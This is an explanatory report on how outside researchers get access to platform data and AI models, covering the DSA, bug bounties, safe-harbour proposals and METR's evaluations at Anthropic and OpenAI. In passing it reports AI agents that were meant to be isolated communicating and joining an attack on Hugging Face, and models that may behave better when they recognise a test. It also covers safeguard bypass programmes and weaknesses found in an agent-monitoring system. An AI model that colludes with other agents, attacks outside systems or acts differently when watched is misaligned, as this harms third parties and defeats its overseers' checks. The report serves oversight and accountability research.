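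A better argument for the charge is that other articles of the DSA oblige large platforms to reduce risks to "civic discourse" or face fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. A platform that fears such a fine may remove lawful posts to be safe, and research using data obtained under Article 40 could supply the evidence against it. The concern is reasonable, but it is an objection to the duty to reduce risks rather than to data access. Closing off the data would make it harder to find out whether platforms are removing too much. Researchers may study that too, because the DSA counts harm to freedom of expression as a systemic risk.

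The dispute has also affected researchers. Alvarado Rincón and colleagues write that the committee published documents naming European disinformation researchers, including people linked to DRI, and that the United States has sanctioned some individuals and organisations involved in enforcing the DSA. Researchers who have a legal right to data may still decide that using it is too risky.

### What the law can't do

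Article 40 covers only the services that the Commission has designated, so smaller platforms can refuse everybody. It is also unclear whether the law helps commercial newsrooms, because a newspaper that makes money from its reporting might fail the test of independence from commercial interests. The decision against X did not concern such a case. The law also doesn't restore posts that have disappeared. Bekavac and Palmieri found that some of the posts missing from TikTok had been viewed millions of times.

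The law's greatest limit is that it covers only risks inside the EU, though researchers anywhere can use it. The Rio de Janeiro laboratory could use it to study Brazilian accounts that try to influence voters in Portugal, but not accounts that try to influence voters in Brazil. Most of the world's social media users live outside the EU, and Article 40 gives nobody a right to data for studying risks that affect only them. A platform could voluntarily offer the same access for research on other countries, since it has to build the system for the EU anyway, but the EU can't require that.

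Britain is in the same position because it left the EU. A taskforce funded by a British research body spent a year studying access to social media data and concluded that researchers there still face significant barriers, according to *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data* (Gardener, 2026). *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026), by the report's lead writer, gives a current example. In August 2026 Meta agreed to new protections for American teenagers, including default time limits, in a settlement that still needed a court's approval, and the British government expects something similar for British users. A researcher in London who wanted to check whether the limits worked could demand data under Article 40 to study teenagers in Dublin but not those in London.

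## Testing AI models from outside: terms of use, account bans and unreleased models

The DSA gives researchers a right to data from the largest platforms, but it covers few AI models. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) found that policymakers in the EU, Britain and the United States recognised the value of outside research on AI but had not obliged developers to allow it. Anyone who wants to test a model without an invitation from its developer must therefore sign up as a customer and accept the developer's terms.

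### What a customer can and can't see

A customer can learn a good deal from a model's answers alone. To test whether a chatbot gives safe advice about chest pain, for example, a researcher could write 200 questions from invented patients, vary their age, sex and language, and ask doctors to mark the replies. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists flaws that outsiders have found in released models, including leaks of private data and weaknesses in languages with little training data.

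An outside tester's results depend partly on how she reaches the model. An API suits a large, uniform test, but patients use a health chatbot through a website or an app, which may remember earlier chats and add its own safety filters. *Testing the Black Box* (2026), a paper on health chatbots, points out that an API test can miss problems caused by these additions. Testing through the website would come closer to what patients see, but companies' terms restrict automated use of the site, and bot detection interrupts automated tests.

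Some information doesn't reach customers by either route.

| Hidden from customers | What a tester can't establish as a result |
|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned | What happened inside the model as it produced an answer |
| Training data | Whether the model had already seen the test questions |
| Full reasoning, the working a model writes before it answers | Whether it reached a good answer for a bad reason, or recognised the question as a test |
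| Usage records | How often real users run into the failure |
| Unannounced changes of version or filter | Whether a different result next month comes from a new model, a new filter or chance |

Harrington and Vermeulen found in 2024 that developers shared nothing about usage trends and withheld training data for legal, reputational and competitive reasons. Most also gave too little information about model versions and any filters they had added for others to repeat a study. Developers show some of the material they keep from the public to evaluators they invite. For instance, Anthropic let Britain's AI Security Institute read the full reasoning of an early version of Claude Opus 4.7, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a comparison of nine AI companies by the non-profit Future of Life Institute.

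The lack of usage records matters more with chatbots than on social media, because a chatbot's false answer appears on one person's screen, where others can't find it as they could a false post on Facebook. The DSA may help a little now that it covers ChatGPT, if regulators start to approve requests for non-public data. Two European watchdog groups, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, had already asked Microsoft in 2024 for data on how people used its Copilot assistant.

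### How developers control outside tests

The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. It forbids users from bypassing the product's guardrails "without prior authorization", including by instructing the model to produce harmful outputs. Testing whether a model refuses dangerous requests requires making some, so a cautious researcher would ask Anthropic first. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) compared the terms of five AI companies and found that all had rules against platform abuse, which often covered breaching guardrails and evading bans.

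A company that suspects a breach of its terms can suspend the account. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney, which sells an image generator, gave no warning or explanation when it repeatedly suspended an artist who had reported that its model had a "visual plagiarism problem". The artist lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions, and blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open a new account. A ban also ends any other research that depends on the account.

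Companies sometimes suspend the wrong people. 凤凰网's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, describes a security researcher whose account OpenAI closed on 23 October 2026 after he used its models to study the software in his own Samsung television. He lost about $500 in credit. An OpenAI researcher said publicly that such blocks were mostly accidents, because the boundary was hard to draw. Eleven days after the ban, the company restored the account and apologised. The man was not testing the model, but a system that wrongly flags his work as an attack could easily do the same to a safety test. His case had also caused an outcry online, which a less well-known researcher couldn't count on.

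Other forms of control are less visible. Rate limits slow large studies. When developers withdraw old models, nobody can repeat the studies that used them. OpenAI, for example, scheduled one of its GPT-4.1 models for shutdown in October 2026. It is also closing the service that let customers train its models further on their own examples. Some terms penalise particular uses of the results. Meta's Llama 2 licence ended access for anyone who used the model's outputs in a lawsuit over intellectual property.

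AI companies have good reason to police what customers ask for. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had stopped some researchers from using its model for possible weapons work (Tom's Guide, *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*). A customer's claim to be a researcher therefore proves little. The company sees only the text of a request, and a safety test can look exactly like an attempt at misuse.

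### The 2024 safe-harbour proposal

In computer security, a safe harbour is a company's promise not to punish people who look for flaws in its systems and report them responsibly. In March 2024 Longpre and 22 co-authors proposed that AI developers make the same promise, in two parts, to people who look for flaws in their models' behaviour.

The legal part is a company's promise not to sue researchers who test its models in good faith. American law gives a company at least two grounds for suing a tester. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers unauthorised access to a computer, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act covers breaking through technical protections. The company would give up claims under both laws and waive any terms of use that forbid the research. It can't waive criminal law, so researchers would still need guidance from governments on content that is illegal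 to generate for any purpose. The worry about lawsuits had some basis, since OpenAI had already argued in court that the New York Times hacked its product when the newspaper tested it for a copyright case.

Under the technical part, which protects researchers' accounts, the company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith research, and would not limit research on the grounds that it might hurt the company's interests. It would have research proposals reviewed independently, offer a transparent way to appeal suspensions and reinstate researchers it had wrongly penalised.

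Researchers would accept duties in return:

- They test only the systems that the company has declared open to testing.
- They report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or for longer if publication would break the law.
- They avoid harming users, destroying data or disrupting the service.
- If they come across private data, they stop, report it and delete their copies.

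Protection would depend on what people did rather than who they were, so journalists and artists could qualify on the same terms as professors. Longpre and colleagues also argued that the company should not be the only judge of good faith. At the time, Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" to judge good faith in their existing safe harbours for security research.

More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025). After reading an early draft, OpenAI had widened its own safe harbour to cover "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". The Knight First Amendment Institute said in 2024 that the scope of this protection was still somewhat unclear. Cohere, a Canadian developer, allowed stress tests of its API but made no explicit legal promise.

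One objection is that criminals would claim to be researchers. This matters little for the legal part, because a company could still sue anyone who broke the rules. The technical part is harder, since a filter has to act within seconds, before anyone can examine the user's conduct. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or non-profits vouch for researchers, give them API keys and answer for any misuse. That seems more workable than relying on appeals, but researchers would again need someone's approval. When the University of Michigan reviewed applications for Meta's Content Library, a similar role, applicants waited four to six weeks.

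A Stanford HAI brief published in February 2025 concluded that none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection to outside researchers. Several of them had promised the White House in 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) later described how companies' terms discourage independent research, and argued that a safe harbour would add to the evidence on AI risks.

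### What five companies offer in 2026

Most companies now run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reports of certain flaws. The table shows the position at the start of June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

| Company | What outsiders may look for | Publication | Top reward | Help with research costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Ways past its filters on biology, and security flaws, in a private programme | Participants may disclose only that the programme exists and that they took part | $35,000 | Usually $1,000 in credits |
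| OpenAI | Ways past GPT-5.5's safeguards on biology, from April to June, by invitation or application | A non-disclosure agreement covers all prompts, answers and findings | $25,000 | Up to $1,000 in credits |
| Google | Flaws and abuse in its AI products, open to almost anyone | The researcher chooses when, after notifying Google | $20,000 | Grants from a fund of $5 million to $15 million a year |
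| Meta | Privacy and security flaws | After Meta has had reasonable time to investigate | $30,000 | None found |
| xAI | Conventional security flaws, but not the model's behaviour | After xAI closes the report | About $20,000 | None found |

Google's terms are the best of the five for a monitor, because a researcher can publish a flaw even if Google doesn't fix it, though some ways of disclosing it forfeit the reward. Participants in the Anthropic and OpenAI programmes who find that a safeguard fails can't tell the public. That ban is defensible for a method of getting dangerous biological instructions out of a model, but harder to defend for how often the safeguards failed, which would help the public judge the product without helping an attacker. xAI's programme doesn't cover findings that the model gives dangerous advice.

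None of this amounts to the technical safe harbour proposed in 2024. Anthropic's policy allows security research, but only on systems that researchers own or have the owner's permission to test, or within an authorised bounty programme. Anthropic owns Claude, so researchers need its permission to test Claude's guardrails. The company may also let approved users work with adjusted safeguards through its Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program. These programmes help people whose legitimate work would otherwise trigger the filters, such as network defenders, but don't offer a general licence to test Claude.

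Researchers given free credits by Anthropic and OpenAI still had to follow the standard usage policies, according to the Future of Life Institute's 2025 index. The companies also choose who gets the credits, which lets them favour research that matches their priorities or threatens them less, as Harrington and Vermeulen point out. Some of Longpre's colleagues had a strong impression that it helped to know people at OpenAI.

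### What a $1,000 grant can show

Suppose a researcher wins $1,000 in credits to test whether an AI agent deletes files that its user has told it to keep. In each run, the agent does a long task on a test computer. At an illustrative price of $3 per run, the credits pay for 333 runs, and the agent deletes no protected files in any of them.

She can't conclude from 333 clean runs that it will never fail. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 333 clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)³³³. That chance drops to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.9 per cent, so she can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than that. A shortcut called the rule of three puts the 95 per cent upper limit after *n* runs without a failure at about 3/*n*, and 3/333 is 0.9 per cent.

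| True failure rate | Chance that 333 runs show no failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | Practically zero |
| 1 in 100 | 3.5 per cent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 72 per cent |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97 per cent |

The grant therefore pays for enough runs to rule out a common failure but not a rare one. A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 100 deletions a day if customers ran the agent a million times a day, and her test would almost certainly have missed it. To bring the upper limit down to 1 in 10,000, she would need 30,000 runs, which would cost $90,000, or 90 such grants.

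Even the 0.9 per cent limit applies only to runs like hers, on the version she tested. If she divided the money among 33 different tasks with ten runs each, the upper limit for any single task would be 26 per cent. The 0.9 per cent also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, because an attacker looks for the input most likely to work instead of picking one at random. And if the agent recognises a test and behaves better in it, more runs won't show how it behaves in real use.

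Finding a failure is stronger evidence than finding none. If an agent deletes a file during a test, and the tester has ruled out a fault in her set-up, that proves the agent can do it. Outside testers on small budgets are therefore much better at showing that a model is unsafe than at showing that it is safe.

### Safeguards that also stop testers

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its stronger Mythos 5 model with filters for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI engineering. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how the filters complicated independent testing. In Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered any question the filters caught. Anthropic's coding tool recorded the switch only in a separate log entry, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model they had measured. The API returned a refusal to the same questions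 unless the tester chose to send them to the older model.

Vals AI, a testing company, gave Fable 5 a set of graduate-level science questions. The model ranked second with 93 per cent when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused, and 94th with 56 per cent when refusals counted as wrong answers. Both figures describe what a customer might get rather than what Fable 5 knows about science. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, declined to run its private questions on the model because Anthropic would have kept a copy of every prompt for 30 days.

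Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that one filter made the model give deliberately weaker answers, without telling the user, when it detected work on building advanced AI models. Anthropic had disclosed this in a paragraph of a 319-page system card and estimated that it affected 0.03 per cent of traffic. After an outcry from researchers, the company apologised the day after the release and said it would make the limits visible. A tester who triggered the filter would have underestimated the model's capabilities, and nothing in the answers would have revealed the error.

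Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, citing national security, and outside testing stopped. A later version, Fable 5.2, went on general release on 9 November. Mythos 5 was never generally released, so only people with Anthropic's permission could test it.

The leading laboratories all have stronger models than the ones they sell. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. The pause is a sensible precaution if the filters are weak, but it also shuts out the independent testers who might find the remaining weaknesses. The public has to rely on Anthropic, and on any evaluators it invites, to judge when the filters are good enough.

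Unreleased models can still do harm, because their developers use them. Anthropic plans to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI finished external safety testing of GPT-5.5 only after deploying it widely inside the company. Jeremy Howard, head of the non-profit research group Fast AI, complained that Anthropic could use Fable 5, its best model, for frontier AI research while weakening it for anyone else who tried to do the same.

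A developer could reduce the loss by giving a few outside researchers access to a withheld model. A university or non-profit could choose the researchers, as the 2024 proposal suggested. This would still need the developer's consent, but it would allow some scrutiny that the developer doesn't direct while keeping the model from the public.

### What open-weight models make possible

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run the models. DeepSeek and Z.ai in China and Mistral in France do this with their most capable models, according to the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI have done it only with weaker ones.

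A researcher who runs a model on her own machines can't lose her account, and the model doesn't change unless she changes it. She can see the probability it gave to each possible next word, examine the activity inside it, and often compare versions from before and after safety training. DeepSeek also publishes snapshots from partway through training, which can help show when a behaviour first appeared. But anyone else can download the same files and train the safeguards away. The index found no protection against this in the DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral models.

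Findings from open models may not apply to the closed models that most people use, because developers train their models differently. On HarmBench, which tests how well models resist attempts to get harmful answers from them, the index gives OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 0.99 out of 1, DeepSeek's V4 Pro 0.68 and Mistral's Large 3 0.47. Someone who had studied only the Mistral model would greatly overestimate how often such attempts succeed on GPT-5.5. Closed products also have filters that downloaded models lack, and the strongest closed models may have abilities that no open model has yet.

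Testing methods transfer from open models to closed ones better than failure rates do. A researcher with a small grant can develop and debug her test on an open model and save her 333 paid runs for the closed model she wants to study.

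## What invited evaluators of AI models are allowed to see and publish

Outsiders need a developer's invitation to test a model before its release or to see how the developer uses AI internally. Invited evaluators see far more than customers do. In return, they usually let the developer remove confidential material from their reports.

### How an evaluator gets in

The developer and the evaluator first agree on what the evaluator may see, how long it has, how it must protect the information, and what the developer may change before publication. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, publishes many of its terms. METR followed four steps to prepare its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

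1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their full reasoning, or raw chains of thought. It also supplied non-public information about how its staff used and monitored the models.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication. They could comment on it but not veto it.

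The last step was an improvement, because earlier agreements had required METR to submit some reports for approval. But a company could leave the exercise without public explanation until it had approved its disclosures, so readers can't know whether a fifth company joined and then withdrew.

Evaluators also have to keep secrets. METR (2026) sorts information into six confidentiality levels. Only the researchers directly involved know the details of an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

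*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the British defence think tank the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), lists the main evaluators.

| Evaluator | Type | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Private | How much substantial work AI can do on its own |
| Apollo Research | Private | Whether models covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend |
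| Irregular | Private | Cybersecurity |
| AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute | Private | Audits of safety and security |
| AI Security Institute (AISI) | British government | Tested 30 models between 2023 and 2025 |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | US government | Tests models before release under voluntary agreements, with a focus on national security since 2025 |

The two government bodies answer to their governments, so their approval means little to a monitor who distrusts both the company and the state. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture to the list of private evaluators.

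Private evaluators depend heavily on developers' consent. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations since 2023, 12 of them marked as partnerships with the developer. The other three covered the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek and Qwen.

### Three kinds of access

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that developers can sign to show they comply with the EU's AI Act, calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators. It does not spell out what that means in practice. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) tries to define appropriate access by separating access to the model, information about it, and time.

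Access to the model ranges from nothing to everything.

| Model access | What the evaluator can do |
|---|---|
| None before release | Test only the product that customers get, with its filters and rate limits |
| Black-box | Send questions and read the answers, sometimes with the chain of thought. The developer may also switch off filters or supply a version that doesn't refuse. |
| Grey-box | Also see some internals, such as activations (the signals inside the model) or the probability the model gave to each possible next word |
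| White-box | See all the internals, including the gradients used in training, and train the model further |

Seeing a model's output probabilities can save an evaluator a lot of work. Suppose a model picks the dangerous option in a multiple-choice question 30 per cent of the time. A black-box tester who asks 100 times will get an estimate with a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. A grey-box tester, who can see the probabilities, can read the 30 per cent from a single reply. With white-box access, a tester could also train the model a little to see whether an ability it had seemed to lack comes back.

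Developers can give invited evaluators information such as the training data, the results of their own tests, the settings in which customers will use the model, and details of its safeguards. This helps evaluators find blind spots and check the developer's claims. For example, they can ask whether a published score came from the model the developer is about to sell or from a specially trained version.

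Evaluators get anywhere from no time to more than 20 business days to test a model before its release. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. With so little time, an evaluator whose test program breaks may not be able to fix and rerun it.

Charnock and colleagues then define three access levels, and match them to the three standards by which the Code judges whether access is appropriate.

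| Level | Model access | Information | Standard in the Code | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | "Best practice" | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | "The state of the art" | A release with much stronger capabilities |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | "More innovative" processes | A step change in capabilities, or a release that depends on the result |

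On this reading, "best practice" is the lowest of the three standards, so a developer could offer little more than an early API key and still call its access best practice. The matching is the researchers' own interpretation, and they expect the standards to change.

METR's four-company exercise combined features of two access levels. METR could question the models and read their reasoning, which is black-box access and therefore AL1. It also received non-public information about capabilities, monitoring and the pace of progress, which was closer to AL2. The assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March, about 20 working days, which is long by current standards. Calling the exercise AL1 would understate what METR learned, while calling it AL2 would overstate how far it could examine the models. A report on an evaluation should therefore describe access to the models, non-public information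 and time separately.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's next large study relied more on information than on tests of a model. Anthropic invited METR to find out whether the company was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any speedup came from using AI in its own research. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

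According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power for training, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR described its access to internal data as "unprecedented". It took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data.

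The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR compared how fast the score had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main calculation | 1.9 times (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same data, other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
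| Calculation with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About twice, though 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it |

METR suggests two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic may have tuned its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals did, or its earlier scores may have understated its progress. For example, if Anthropic's recorded score used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, the speed-up is 1.9. But if its earlier models were really improving by 13 points a year, the speed-up would be only about 1.5.

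METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, but stressed how uncertain this was. If the rate rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. Chan and Huamani (2026) write in the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR confidently ruled out growth in computing power as the cause. METR also found no shortage of computing power or data holding Anthropic back. It concluded that AI could not yet, entirely on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers described signs that this might come soon.

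The estimate covers only "well-specified" tasks, which a program or another model can mark. Progress may have been slower on tasks where people disagree about what a good result looks like.

### What Anthropic redacted

Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could say that information had been redacted and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR wrote that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

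Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is more plausible here than in most studies, because evidence of why Anthropic's research has sped up could also show rivals how to speed up theirs. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to slow down, so the company can argue that secrecy serves safety as well, though it also protects Anthropic's commercial lead. The agreement let Anthropic decide what to delete, so nobody outside the two organisations can judge whether each deletion was necessary.

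The missing evidence matters more because METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. Members of METR's team disagreed with each other, and readers who can't see the evidence can't judge who was right.

METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report with a private one, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the difference. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and described it as more likely too high than too low, but said that a factor above 2 was plausible overall. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration factor of 1.97.

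The public wording was literally accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it gave readers the impression of a much larger gap. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative, and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early-warning threshold for AI-driven research.

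Anthropic had faced similar criticism in May, when METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report's argument relied partly on a staff survey, and METR considered the survey's sample size, questions and framing too weak to reveal much about risk.

### What a reader can check

Readers can test public models on public benchmarks to see whether Anthropic's released models have improved unusually fast, and they can see how much METR's result changes when METR changes its method. They can't check the scores of unreleased models, the records of how staff used AI, or the interviews. The 80 per cent figure is the hardest to check because it depends most on judgement about what happened inside the company.

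Uncertainty about the speed-up greatly affects forecasts. Suppose an AI system able to replace the best human researchers was three years away at the old rate of progress.

| If progress is now faster by a factor of | Years until the system arrives |
|---|---|
| 1.3 | 2.3 |
| 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1 |

These figures assume the new rate stays constant, but METR's main worry is that AI could make each round of improvement faster than the last.

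Public forecasts already rely on estimates of this kind. On 10 November the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research. Anyone who wants to dispute such a forecast will soon need data that only the laboratory and its invited evaluators have seen.

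### Six days at OpenAI

METR had less time for its other major inquiry of 2026 but could publish more of its evidence. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit, to study how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

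OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. It invited the team back for two days in early August to answer the team's questions about how OpenAI had assembled the data, and for two more in mid-August to supply fuller records after the team pointed out gaps. A company can refuse such requests, and METR said OpenAI's openness had made the report much stronger.

On 28 July, the day before the first visit, METR published its view, summarised by The Decoder, of what a thorough outside inquiry into an incident like this needs. The team got some of what METR considered necessary.

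| What METR said an inquiry needs | What the team had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The chance to run the models involved and reproduce the behaviour | Experiments of its own, as part of work that used about $400,000 in free API credits |
| Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files, with a small fraction of the activity missing |
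| Interviews with staff | Staff who answered questions during the visits |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | No mandate, since OpenAI left earlier incidents in training out of the scope |

OpenAI also limited the team to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The company's internal investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat were also out of scope. The report can therefore support conclusions about what the agents did in those weeks, but not about whether OpenAI should have foreseen the attack.

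The evaluators also had too many records to read themselves. There were more than a thousand very long transcripts, and three people had only a few days to go through them. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said were often unreliable.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but METR reported that, except where noted, the company had removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only 30 of them in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. This restriction is much milder than Anthropic's, partly because records of agents misbehaving reveal less about how to build a better model than records of how a company speeds up its research.

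A month later, Ajeya Cotra, one of the two METR investigators, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that such evidence should be published so that outside scientists can form their own view instead of trusting an evaluator's judgement. She wrote that publication would also let companies copy one another's safety methods, bring in researchers who don't profit from faster development, and expose weak or overly friendly evaluators. She thought the OpenAI report came fairly close to this level of transparency, and told readers that "your interpretation of what it means is about as good as mine". The Anthropic study, published six weeks after her article, fell well short of it.

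### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

Evaluators also depend on employees willing to talk to them. On 9 October OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a joint letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement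 on safety.

The two accounts are partly compatible. An employee may have permission to talk to an evaluator and still send it something he should not have, or use an unapproved channel. A company may also enforce a vague rule more strictly against people whose messages embarrass it. Outsiders would need to see the messages, the policy and how OpenAI had treated similar lapses to choose between these explanations.

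Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they may make other employees more careful about what they tell evaluators. Someone who reads that a colleague lost his job over his contacts with METR has good reason to say little. The company could reduce that fear by stating in writing what information staff may share with evaluators and through which channels.

OpenAI continued to work with METR. On 22 October, according to METR's *Updates*, METR published the results of a three-week stress test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. One METR employee and one Redwood Research employee ran the test and found several new weaknesses.

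### The security case for narrow access

Developers have good reasons to limit what evaluators see. Hurel and colleagues identify seven security risks. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| Risk | How it could arise from an evaluation |
|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone copies the weights from an evaluator's computer. |
| Capability reconstruction | A rival trains its own model on answers an evaluator has collected. |
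| Model manipulation | Someone with permission to train the model tampers with it. |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | A way around the filters leaks from a draft report. |
| Accidental exposure | An evaluator leaves files on a public server. |
| Credential compromise | An attacker steals an evaluator's API key. |
| Access persistence | An evaluator's account stays open after the work ends. |

Their Access–Risk Matrix rates how serious each risk is for six types of access, from sending queries to reaching the model's internals, training data and computing infrastructure. They assign safeguards to the developer, the evaluator or both, following principles such as giving people only the access they need and only for as long as they need it. They also want the industry to agree on shared access tiers and standards, so that evaluators don't have to negotiate everything from scratch with each company.

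METR has already had two security incidents. In March 2026 attackers stole one of its API keys for public models and used a substantial amount of credit, as METR (2026) disclosed in August. In May attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. It called the incidents near-misses and spent more on security. An evaluator that held the weights of several companies' unreleased models would be a far more attractive target.

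Most of the danger comes from copying sensitive material onto outside machines, which developers can avoid without refusing access. Charnock and colleagues suggest accounts that expire automatically, reading rooms on the developer's premises, and special APIs that offer some grey-box and white-box tools without handing over the weights. Anthropic has adopted a version of this by giving six METR employees company equipment and a place in its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), though it can still require some redactions.

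Security is therefore a strong reason to withhold model weights and methods of getting past safeguards. It is a weaker reason to withhold a sentence about how fast a company's research is moving, which nobody could use to steal a model. The RUSI project had Google's support, and staff of AI companies took part in its workshops. Its severity ratings are indicative judgements, and companies that want to limit access benefit from high ratings, though this does not make the list of risks wrong.

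### Evaluators who need the company's goodwill

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because a bank can't opt out of supervision, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. He also objects that METR has only about 35 employees to watch a company of thousands, that free tokens are worth a lot of money, and that some METR staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, as METR acknowledges.

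The objection about credits is the easiest to answer, because the $400,000 in credits that METR used at OpenAI was less than 1 per cent of the roughly $71 million in funding commitments METR announced in August. Losing a company's credits would not bankrupt METR, and the funding should let it hire more people. The influence of social ties is harder to assess from outside, though METR's published criticism of two Anthropic risk reports suggests that they have not kept it quiet.

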